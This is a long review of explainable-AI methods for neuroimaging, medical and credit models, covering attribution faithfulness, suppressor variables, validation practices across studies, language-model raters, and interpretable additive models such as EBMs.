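No method did well on both plausibility and faithfulness. A "yes" means only that a method did well compared with the others. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2022), found the same split. It trained other networks on the same three datasets and used only the GLM as a reference. The scrambling results were less consistent, since DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did comparably well in the earlier version.

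In the maps for people looking at faces, most methods highlighted the fusiform face area, which is known to respond to faces. The GLM also linked faces to parts of the superior temporal gyrus, the supramarginal gyrus and the precuneus. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation highlighted these other areas too, but most of the more faithful methods did not.

#### Why the two goals conflict

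Thomas and colleagues attribute the conflict to redundancy. Activity in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together, so a network can recognize faces from only a few of them. A faithful map then shows only those few, while the GLM marks every voxel associated with faces.

Redundancy explains why faithful maps are smaller than the GLM's, but not why gradient maps are larger, since a voxel the network doesn't use also has a gradient of zero. The researchers add that gradients mark every voxel where a change would alter the output, even if that voxel contributed little to the decision. Suppose one voxel has a value of 0.1 and a slope of 5, and another has a value of 2 and a slope of 1. The first has the larger gradient, but setting its value to zero lowers the output by only 0.5, compared with 2 for the second.

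The deletion test therefore favours methods that take a voxel's value into account, as all five faithful methods do. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad are also at a disadvantage because they ignore the sign of the slope, so they can rank a voxel highly even if it counted against the correct answer. A test that changed each voxel slightly might rank the methods differently. In some cases accuracy fell below chance as more voxels were removed, which means the network was making systematic errors. A fall to chance therefore does not prove that all the useful information had gone.

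The maps may also be misleading because people saw different things in the two tasks. They looked at a photograph during the rejection task and a cross during the heat task. A network could tell the tasks apart by activity in the visual areas, and a faithful map would highlight those areas. A GLM comparing the tasks could highlight them too, so the maps would agree without revealing anything about rejection.

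#### Which method to use

Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT SHAP for understanding the network, or DeepLIFT if computing time is short. They suggest integrated gradients where DeepLIFT is hard to implement. For understanding the brain, they recommend guided backpropagation for convolutional networks with ReLU units and plain gradients for other networks.

The second recommendation is harder to defend. Researchers who choose a method because its maps resemble the GLM's will learn little that they could not have learned from the GLM. A network is most useful where it finds patterns the GLM misses, such as those that are informative only across several voxels together. In those cases researchers need to know what the network used, and a less faithful method is a poor guide to that. Thomas and colleagues do advise comparing every explanation with standard analyses, and warn that networks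 may learn shortcuts such as patients' head movements.

### Simulated EEG with a known answer

With real recordings, nobody knows exactly where the signal is. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal therefore simulated EEG by placing artificial sources in a model of the head and calculating what 62 electrodes would record. They trained convolutional networks on three tasks:

- **Timing:** recognize brief signals that differed mainly in when they occurred, with some differences in direction or source.
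- **Frequency:** identify which of four frequency bands contained a burst of activity.
- **Location:** tell whether the signal came from the left or right half of the brain.

The noise ranged from about twice to about 200 times the power of the signal. As noise increased, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 73.7% for timing, from 98.0% to 42.0% for frequency and from 99.0% to 71.7% for location. Chance accuracy was 25% for timing and frequency and 50% for location.

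For timing and frequency, the researchers measured how much of the attribution fell on the part of the recording that contained the signal. DeepLIFT did best of the 12 methods. LRP and input times gradient followed closely, with nearly identical results to each other, as expected in a network with ReLU units. Grad-CAM was poor at timing because of its coarse grid.

Grad-CAM was among the best methods at locating the signal, though it deteriorated faster than others under heavy noise. The scoring may have helped it. Tissue conducts a signal to every electrode, so the maps were scored against a pattern spread over the whole scalp. A network may need only a few electrodes to tell left from right, so a map that accurately shows which electrodes the network uses could match the full pattern badly, as with fMRI.

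The timing score has a similar weakness. The simulated brain noise was "pink", meaning that its values are related over time, so a network could use the moments before a signal to estimate the noise during it. A faithful attribution would then credit those moments, which would be scored as an error. The study does not show whether the networks used the earlier moments in this way.

When researchers scrambled the weights or labels, they got nearly the opposite result from the fMRI study. Plain gradients, the most common method in the EEG studies they reviewed, did badly because they changed little after the scrambling. Guided backpropagation also did badly, while DeepLIFT, LRP and input times gradient did well. The two studies used different data and different measures of similarity, which may explain why their results differed. A laboratory should therefore run these checks on its own network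 and recordings instead of relying on a published ranking.

The systematic review *The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research* reports that deep learning studies of EEG in autism still rely mainly on post hoc explanation methods. *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* raises the familiar concerns that altering inputs can make them unrealistic and that gradient maps may be unreliable.

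### An input that helps without carrying the signal

Suppose one electrode records a brain signal mixed with noise, and a second electrode records only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The signal is 1 when the person sees a face and −1 otherwise. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, x₁ is 3, x₂ is 2 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, SHAP, integrated gradients and LRP's basic rule all attribute 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂.

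These attributions are faithful to the model. Setting x₂ alone to zero would raise the output by 2, from 1 to 3. But x₂ on its own carries no information about the signal, as the table shows for noise that is equally likely to be 2, 0 or −2.

| Signal | Noise (x₂) | x₁ | Output | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
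| 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

The attributions of x₂ are the same whether or not the person sees a face. Their average size is 1.33, compared with 1.67 for x₁, so a chart of global importance would give the second electrode 44% of the total. A researcher could easily conclude that this electrode sits over tissue involved in seeing faces. A deletion test would seem to confirm this, because the output has the right sign in only four of the six cases when x₂ is set to zero.

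An input like x₂ is a suppressor variable. The idea comes from statistics and psychological testing, and *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) cites work by Horst and colleagues (1941) and Conger (1974). Suppose an employer uses a written test to predict how well people will repair engines. Slow readers score too low for their mechanical skill. Even if a reading test does not predict repair skill on its own, using it to correct the written scores improves the prediction. The correction lowers the predictions for good readers, although reading well does not make them worse mechanics.

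Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, mathematically derived the attributions for a similar problem. SHAP, conditional SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and a simple deletion test all assigned importance to the suppressor. In the table's second row, conditional SHAP would give each electrode 0.5.

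### Should a correct explanation leave suppressors out?

What explanations of brain-signal models reveal depends on what the explanations are for. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The surgeon needs to know where a function originates, but a decoder's weights could point to an area that only helps cancel noise.

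Their 2014 paper proposed converting a linear model's weights into an "activation pattern", which is the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the two-electrode example, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the pattern leaves out the suppressor. Brain researchers have adopted the method. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity because raw weights can highlight places with no relevant signal. The 2016 tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* warns that the patterns are unreliable when the model decodes poorly.

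In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) extend the criticism to explanation methods in general. They propose that a method should assign importance to an input only if that input is statistically associated with the target. They argue that without this property, attributions cannot reliably support scientific discovery or help people find faults in a model. For example, a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age, and a model might use age only to correct for the normal rise in blood pressure as people get older. A doctor who saw a high attribution for age could wrongly conclude that age affects the risk. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define what an explanation should establish before designing a method, and then test the method on data with known answers.

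The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to "use" an input. Changing x₂ in the data file while leaving x₁ alone changes the output, but if the noise itself changes, both electrodes record the change and the output stays the same. Attributions and deletion tests describe the first case, while a scientist studying the brain usually cares about the second.

There are good reasons to keep suppressors in some explanations. If the second electrode comes loose and records zero, the output jumps from 1 to 3, and an engineer who had been told the electrode was unimportant would look for the fault in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may need a list of every input a model uses. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to reject suppressors in simulations, but according to the paper, the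 effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ widely between fields.

The proposed association test can also reject inputs that matter. Suppose two brain areas can each be at −1 or 1, and the mental state depends on their product. Neither area alone predicts the state, so the activation pattern would be zero for both, even though together they determine it. Martin and Haufe use a similar example to argue that examining inputs one at a time is not enough.

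Martin and Haufe's alternative uses knowledge of causes. They illustrate it with a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, with some random variation. After 20 grams, the expected reading is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. After 100 grams, it is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it. A reading of 130 therefore suggests diabetes after the small breakfast but not after the large one. Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative attribution, as if it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's method calculates what one could learn about diabetes from breakfast if someone had set the glucose level directly, and gives breakfast no importance. The method requires knowing what causes what, which is often what brain researchers are trying to find out.

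A better baseline can help too. In the electrode example, a baseline with the same noise but no signal has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2, and the attributions become 1 and 0. Wilming and colleagues describe a version for deep networks, but it requires an estimate of the noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) instead extends the activation pattern to non-linear models. Haufe and colleagues report that such extensions have improved results on benchmarks with known answers, but guarantee that highlighted inputs are associated with the target only under certain conditions.

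For linear decoders, *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) suggests the simpler remedy of interpreting accuracy instead of weights. Similarly, when a deep network's map highlights an area that the GLM does not, researchers can train a new decoder on that area alone. If the decoder predicts the mental state in new people, the area carries information that the GLM missed. If it does no better than chance, the area may be a suppressor or may matter only in combination with others. Testing the area's likely partner alone can help separate these possibilities. In the suppressor example, x₁ still predicts the signal better than chance without x₂, while in the product example neither area predicts anything by itself. Even a successful decoder would not be enough for the surgeon, because an area can respond to a mental state without being needed for it. The surgeon would also need evidence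 of what happens when the area is disrupted.

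## How often do studies check that an explanation is accurate?

Few studies test whether their explanations accurately describe the model, a property called faithfulness. In medical imaging, researchers who check explanations mostly ask experts whether they look right. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) found that none of the 61 studies they reviewed in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* tested faithfulness. Estimates of how many papers involve people in evaluation range from 0.7% to 44%, mainly because the reviews counted different things.

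### Four kinds of validation

Many papers include a heat map or a SHAP chart with a comment that it makes sense. Others compare the explanation with experts' opinions or known risk factors, which measures plausibility. Some test faithfulness or stability, for instance by deleting the top-ranked inputs or adding noise. Others measure how the explanation affects people, such as whether it helps doctors diagnose more accurately.

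Reviews use their own categories, so their counts only partly fit these four kinds. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2023) covered papers from AI conferences. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) covered radiology studies, 70% of which used deep networks. The closest count for psychology comes from *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025), but only five of its 13 studies used deep learning.

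| Review and field | Papers reviewed | Only a figure with comment | Agreement with experts or prior knowledge | Test of faithfulness or stability | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues: AI conferences | 312 papers introducing an explanation method at 12 conferences, 2014–2020; title search in May 2021 | 33% | | | 22% ran a user study |
| Finance | | | | | |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues: cancer imaging | 371 peer-reviewed studies in English with a focus on explainability, 2017–2024; last search in October 2025 | 178 reported no validation | 104 used experts or users; 8 used clinical knowledge | | |
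| Al-Hammad and colleagues: dental imaging | 61 original studies in English that explained a model of patients' images; search in April and May 2026 | 27 made a qualitative assessment | 28 had expert review | 0 tested faithfulness | 16 had reader studies |
| Shankar and colleagues: speech and cognitive decline | 13 studies that explained a model detecting Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment; search up to May 2025 | | 3 had expert review | 5 ran technical tests, 1 of them for faithfulness | 3 ran user studies |

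One study can appear in several columns. An empty cell means there is no separate count, though studies may still have run that check. The finance review's count of articles that evaluated a new method or framework does not show which kind of check those articles used.

Nauta and colleagues also report that 58% of the conference papers measured the quality of their explanations numerically. That figure can't go in either of the two empty columns because it combines faithfulness tests with measures of agreement, such as overlap with a region an expert has marked. Researchers measured only one property in 73 papers, most often "coherence", the review's term for plausibility. Coherence was one of the two most commonly measured properties overall, ahead of "correctness". However, the review lists some deletion tests under a different heading, so faithfulness tests were more common than the ranking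 of correctness suggests.

The review also counts agreement between explanation methods as coherence, but such agreement does not test faithfulness. Aravindkumar and colleagues found that many medical studies combined methods such as SHAP and LIME to cross-check their interpretations.

Of 371 cancer imaging studies, 10 validated their explanations mainly with numerical measures and 74 combined two or more kinds of validation, so at most 84 (23%) used a numerical measure. The number that tested whether explanations were faithful to the model must be smaller, because most of these measures scored the model's predictions instead of its explanations.

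The imbalance is clearest in the dental studies. Of the 61, 56 checked in some way that the explanation pointed to a sensible place, usually by eye, but only six formally compared it with marked regions or similar references. In the 16 reader studies, people assessed cases or model outputs, so these studies did not necessarily measure the effect of the explanations.

Ordinary applied studies can test their explanations. *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis* describes adding noise to a deep network's inputs and measuring how much its Grad-CAM++ maps and SHAP values changed. The researchers also masked the highlighted regions and removed the top-ranked clinical features, then recorded how much the network's confidence fell.

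### How many papers involve people?

The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainability. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested human evaluation. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had run some kind of human study.

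The search probably missed many studies. It covered only titles and abstracts, and looked for "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It could miss an abstract that described a "user study" with 40 "participants", or one that reported that 12 cardiologists rated the explanations. It would also miss a paper that mentioned its human study only in the main text.

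Suh and colleagues argue that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations with people. They could check this by reading a random sample of the 18,001 papers their search left out. For example, if 15 of 300 sampled papers reported a human study, that would suggest about 900 among the 18,001, and the estimated share would rise from 0.7% to 5.6%.

Many of the human studies they did find were weak. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked little more than whether people thought an explanation was "explainable", or compared it with an obviously worse one.

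Nauta and colleagues reported an earlier and much higher estimate, with user studies in 22% of 312 papers. Under a quarter of those user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 5% of all the papers. Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025) report the highest figure in *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*, with 44% of papers proposing human-centred validation.

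These figures do not show a decline or a recovery, because the three reviews differ in which papers they included and how they counted:

- Suh and colleagues started with any paper that matched their search terms, including papers that did not introduce a method, and relied on abstracts to find human studies.
- Nauta and colleagues read the main text of papers that introduced a method at prominent conferences, so they could find user studies that the abstracts left out.
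- Eshkiki and colleagues narrowed 1,578 search results to 43 papers published between March 2023 and October 2025 that they considered particularly relevant. They also counted papers that proposed human-centred validation, which is not the same as carrying it out.

None of the three figures shows how often researchers test faithfulness.

### Why checks are rare

Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare theirs with and no agreed standard for a good result. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* contrasts this with prediction, where researchers know which measures reviewers expect, such as the AUC.

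The same paper proposes measuring faithfulness by training a second model on the features SHAP selects and comparing its predictions with the original model's. That test can fail when inputs are correlated. Suppose a bank's model relies on an applicant's postcode, but SHAP selects the branch where they applied. A second model trained on the branch might match the original's predictions almost every time, so the wrong explanation would pass the test.

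Testing an explanation also takes far more work than drawing a chart of it. Fotopoulos and colleagues attribute the popularity of heat maps and SHAP partly to how easy they are to use. A tester has to choose how to replace deleted inputs, run random controls and generate explanations for many altered cases. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and explanation method on 30 cases, with ten noisy copies of each, so the stability test alone required 3,600 extra explanations.

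Other researchers often cannot run the missing tests themselves. Only 65 of the 371 cancer imaging studies shared any code.

Perhaps the most damaging reason is that many researchers accept agreement with prior knowledge as confirmation that an explanation is accurate. Shankar and colleagues, for example, describe comparing a model's behaviour with clinical knowledge as a way of "validating that the model is learning clinically relevant patterns" and not spurious ones. This comparison works only if the explanation is faithful to the model, which the researchers have yet to establish.

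Suppose a team trains 100 networks to detect pneumonia, and 20 of them rely on a hospital's marker in the image instead of the lungs. A faithful explanation method highlights the marker for those 20 networks and the lungs for the other 80, so radiologists approve 80% of its maps. They approve every map from a method that always highlights the lungs, regardless of what the network relies on. If the team chooses the method with the higher approval rate, it will miss all 20 faulty networks.

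### Scorecards and trust scores

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scorecard for explanations in medical devices. All four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the scorecard is not a requirement. The scorecard describes the explanation method, its intended use and its known failures, then reports results for consistency (stability), plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and usefulness.

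They tried the first three on a deep network that looks for lesions in 150 synthetic mammograms. As they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images, the network's accuracy stayed steady but its heat maps changed noticeably.

The scorecard would make missing tests easy to spot, but the proposed order of testing repeats the problem with prior knowledge. Lago and colleagues want to test plausibility before fidelity, so that explanations that look wrong need no further testing. But their example of a faithful explanation shows a flawed classifier using patient information in the background of an image. That explanation would fail the plausibility test before anyone measured its fidelity. Testing fidelity first would avoid this, and a faithful explanation that looked wrong would count as evidence against the model.

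One of their examples of high fidelity is also doubtful. When they removed the most strongly highlighted region from an image, the heat map changed a great deal but the network's prediction stayed the same. They take the change in the map as a sign of high fidelity, but in a deletion test, an unchanged prediction would suggest that the region had mattered little. The framework sets no pass marks, so a developer could report a result like this without anyone having to decide whether it was good enough.

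Ralinirina and colleagues go further and combine stability and fidelity into a single "Trust Score". They tested it on tree ensembles and neural networks that predicted malnutrition in Madagascar from 253 records. Their measure of fidelity is

fidelity = 1 − (change in output after removing the top features / original output)

The paper interprets a fidelity score near 1 as showing that removing the top features noticeably changed the prediction, but with this formula, a score near 1 means the prediction barely changed. If removing the features lowers an output from 0.80 to 0.20, fidelity is 0.25. If the model ignores those features and the output stays at 0.80, fidelity is 1.

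The error affects the paper's conclusions. For the original neural network, removing LIME's top three features gave a fidelity of 0.984, which the paper cites as evidence that they were important. But under the formula, that score means that removing them changed the output by only 1.6% on average, compared with 16.1% for SHAP's top three. LIME has a higher published Trust Score than SHAP (0.812 to 0.729), but if fidelity is defined as the relative change in output, SHAP scores higher (about 0.47 to 0.43).

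Even with the formula corrected, a stable but completely unfaithful explanation could receive half the maximum score. Reporting the stability and faithfulness results separately, with a random control for the deletion test, would be more informative.

### Can a language model rate faithfulness?

Language models could make evaluation cheaper by replacing some human raters. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity and faithfulness. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and three other methods, applied to logistic regressions, tree ensembles and neural networks on tabular data.

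GPT-5.4 received each explanation along with the type of model, the name of the explanation method and a description of the task. For explanations of single cases, it also received the prediction and some of the inputs. It could not run the model, so it could not determine what information the model had used.

Suppose two lenders' networks predict the same risk for an applicant, one because of her postcode and the other because of her missed payments. Both lenders submit the same chart, with missed payments at the top. Only the second lender's chart correctly shows what its network relied on, but a rater given the same information about both has no basis for rating them differently.

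The results fit this argument. The choice of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings, so GPT-5.4 may largely have been rating each method's reputation. For SHAP and LIME, the ratings barely correlated with the results of a deletion test (−0.13). They correlated much more strongly with stability (0.66 to 0.75), which GPT-5.4 could not have observed because it saw one explanation at a time. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest that this correlation may arise partly because SHAP is both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

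GPT-5.4's average ratings also correlated fairly well (0.69) with those of 48 people recruited online. This comparison covered only four explanations of a single case, each rated on all eight qualities. Part of the agreement may arise because both people and GPT-5.4 rated the explanations higher for clarity than for usefulness in making decisions. Like GPT-5.4, the participants could not run the model, so both could judge only how faithful an explanation seemed.

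Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present the ratings as a complement to human studies and technical tests. The ratings are better suited to finding explanations that are hard to read than ones that are wrong. A language model would be more useful for checking faithfulness if it could run the model under study. It could change the inputs named in an explanation, record how the output changes and repeat the test with random inputs. Other researchers could then check the measurements without trusting the language model's judgement.

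## Would a model that can be read directly serve better?

Few studies check whether their explanations match the model. A model that can be read directly avoids this problem because it needs no separate explanation. For many decisions based on tabular data, using one would reduce accuracy only slightly and make some faults much easier to find. But the newest deep networks now clearly outperform other models on tabular data, and image models described as readable still use a deep network for most of their computation. Reading a model also shows only what it computes, so someone who knows the field still has to judge whether that makes sense.

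### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people should replace opaque models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining them. Her first argument is that separate explanations are unreliable. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether her case is one of those. This objection applies more to LIME than to SHAP, because SHAP values can be exact for a tree ensemble, though even exact values can still mislead people about what to change.

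A readable model avoids the problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. Rudin adds that such a model usually predicts about as well as an opaque one when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or the number of missed payments. If she is right, using an opaque model on such data risks giving wrong explanations, usually for little or no gain in accuracy.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the risk tool used in US courts. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS needs over 130 answers, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. Neither model includes the seriousness of the current charge. A judge can see this from the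 three rules and allow for it, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that COMPAS leaves it out.

Rudin's example from finance is a 2018 contest run by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. Entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Her team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well on the contest's data.

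Rudin considers a rule banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the organization using the opaque model must prove that no such readable model exists. In practice nobody could prove this, because some readable models will always be untried. Rudin also makes a milder proposal that is easier to enforce, in which anyone who introduces an opaque model would have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

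### How an additive model works

The readable models that compete best on tabular data are mostly generalized additive models. They compute

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve for one input. In a linear model every curve is a straight line. An additive model learns the shape from the data, so risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. To explain an output, a person finds the applicant's or patient's value on each curve and adds up the heights.

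For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. If one input adds 1 to that score, the risk rises to about 23%.

Many additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as the extra 0.20 that the invented loan model adds when missed payments are combined with high debt. The formula shows this joint effect directly, but a lender that has to rank the reasons for a refusal must still decide how to assign the 0.20 to those reasons.

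The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a modern version. It builds each curve by adding up many small decision trees that each use only one input or one pair of inputs.

### Why the model rated asthma patients as safer

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which learned if-then rules, had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

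The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

The project team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. The team knew how to correct it but did not know what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain, so it chose logistic regression.

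In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Their additive model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of inputs. It too gave asthma a negative risk score. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

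Reading the model exposed the fault because asthma has its own graph, which a doctor going through the terms will see. Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed it, since the asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. A SHAP chart of a network might have raised the same suspicion about asthma. But reading all 56 terms of the additive model shows everything that model can do, and a SHAP chart gives no such assurance about a network.

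The graph showing that asthma lowers the predicted risk looks no more suspicious than the one showing that cancer raises it. Only someone who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would question the asthma graph, and finding the cause of the pattern required knowing where hospitals send such patients. Some graphs puzzled even the researchers. The predicted risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because people retire and change insurance, and again at 86, which could reflect different treatment or be an artefact of the model.

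Once doctors recognize the fault, they can delete the asthma term or redraw it. This is safer than removing asthma from the data and retraining, because the model could then learn the same fault from a correlated input such as wheezing. But the data include few asthma patients who went without intensive care, so they cannot show how high the redrawn line should be.

### Readable models that are too large to read

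Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. Studying each term's graph for one minute would take more than 74 hours, so the researchers examined only the six largest terms for each of three patients.

For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the four largest terms in the additive model were based on the number of hospital stays over the patient's whole history, the last 12 months, the last six months and the last three months. These contributions are exact, but they split the effect of frequent admission across four terms. Correlated inputs therefore make an additive model harder to interpret, much as they do with SHAP.

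Even a small, readable model can suggest unnecessary reasons for a decision. For example, a decision tree might first split applicants by whether they have high debt, then reject anyone with missed payments in either group. The path for an applicant with both problems includes both, although her debt made no difference. *No silver bullet*, a reply to Rudin, argues that people inspecting a model cannot reliably find explanations that are correct and free of such redundant reasons. It recommends computing these explanations, which is fast for decision trees and lists of rules.

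### How much accuracy does readability cost?

On the two medical tasks, the readable additive model with pairs performed about as well as tree ensembles. For pneumonia, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. For readmission, its AUC was 0.7833, compared with 0.7835 for boosted trees and 0.752 for logistic regression.

Broader comparisons with neural networks give similar results, but mostly for small networks. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs. The review is weak evidence about deep networks in hospitals because only 25 of the datasets came from health research, and 70% of the networks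 whose number of hidden layers was reported had only one.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 benchmark tables. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) describe that study as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Their own study compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 tables. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no outcomes, such as default or disease, so a lender or hospital should try several before concluding that readable models are not accurate enough.

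Newer deep networks have changed the comparison. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the October 2026 standings of TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 data tables. Its Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, reflect how often one method beats another, with a basic random forest set at 1,000. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each data table was than that of the method listed.

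| Method (best version) | Kind of model | Elo | Error reduction with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Readable | 988 | 34% |
| EBM | Readable, additive | 1,254 | 21% |
| LightGBM | Tree ensemble | 1,411 | 17% |
| RealMLP | Deep network trained on each table | 1,476 | 15% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained deep network | 1,957 | 4% |

By the usual Elo formula, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of tables, and Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on about 98%. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the EBM's accuracy comparable to that of XGBoost and random forests. The EBM's errors are roughly similar in size to theirs, but its gap to the best networks is larger. If error means 1 minus the AUC, a 21% reduction in error would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.84. The gap for a particular lender or hospital may not be this large, because the average mixes different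 kinds of task and uses the best method for each table, chosen in hindsight. The standings also do not show results for credit or health data separately.

This lead is recent. In the original *TabArena* (2025) ranking, the best network was only 37 points ahead of LightGBM. Pretrained networks are trained on a very large number of other tables. They can then make predictions on a new table without retraining, using labelled rows from it as input along with the case to predict. Their output therefore depends on those rows as well as the applicant's own data, which makes it even harder to trace.

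The lead also weakens Rudin's theoretical reason for expecting accurate readable models to exist. She argues that if many different models predict almost equally well, at least one of them is probably readable. When she wrote, she could measure "almost equally well" against boosted trees. If one kind of network is far ahead of everything else, fewer models are nearly as good, and possibly none of them is readable.

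For credit, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark in which ensembles consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. The FinRegLab study found a similar gap between logistic regression and XGBoost, but XGBoost received many extra inputs, which may explain part of the gap.

The hybrid paper keeps a logistic regression and adds a correction for patterns the regression misses. The correction's weight depends on how uncertain the regression's prediction is for each applicant. The model can be read directly only when the correction is small. If the correction turns an approval into a refusal, reasons taken from the regression alone would not be the actual reasons for the decision.

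A more accurate model can also cost a lender more. In *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025), a neural network was 0.68% more accurate than XGBoost, but XGBoost cost the bank less because it made fewer of the most expensive errors. Neither model was readable, but a lender considering an additive model should also compare what each model's errors would cost.

Lower accuracy can do more harm in medicine. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This is a good reason to accept an opaque model if a trial has shown its benefits, but a poor reason to choose a model because it has the highest AUC on old records, as the case of the asthma patients shows.

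### Readable parts inside image networks

An additive model of an X-ray would need a curve for every pixel, and a doctor can't interpret a single pixel on its own. Designers therefore use a deep network to process the image, and they make only the last step readable.

A concept-based network first scores findings that people have named, then predicts from those scores alone. A hypothetical network might compute a pneumonia score as 2 × consolidation + 1 × fluid. The melanoma system that listed features such as black dots works similarly. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that building explanations into a model in this way can reduce its accuracy.

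A prototype network compares parts of an image with parts of training images that it has stored as typical of each class. To identify a bird, it might find that the head and throat resemble stored images of a sparrow's head and throat. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, and stresses that they actually use these similarities to classify the image.

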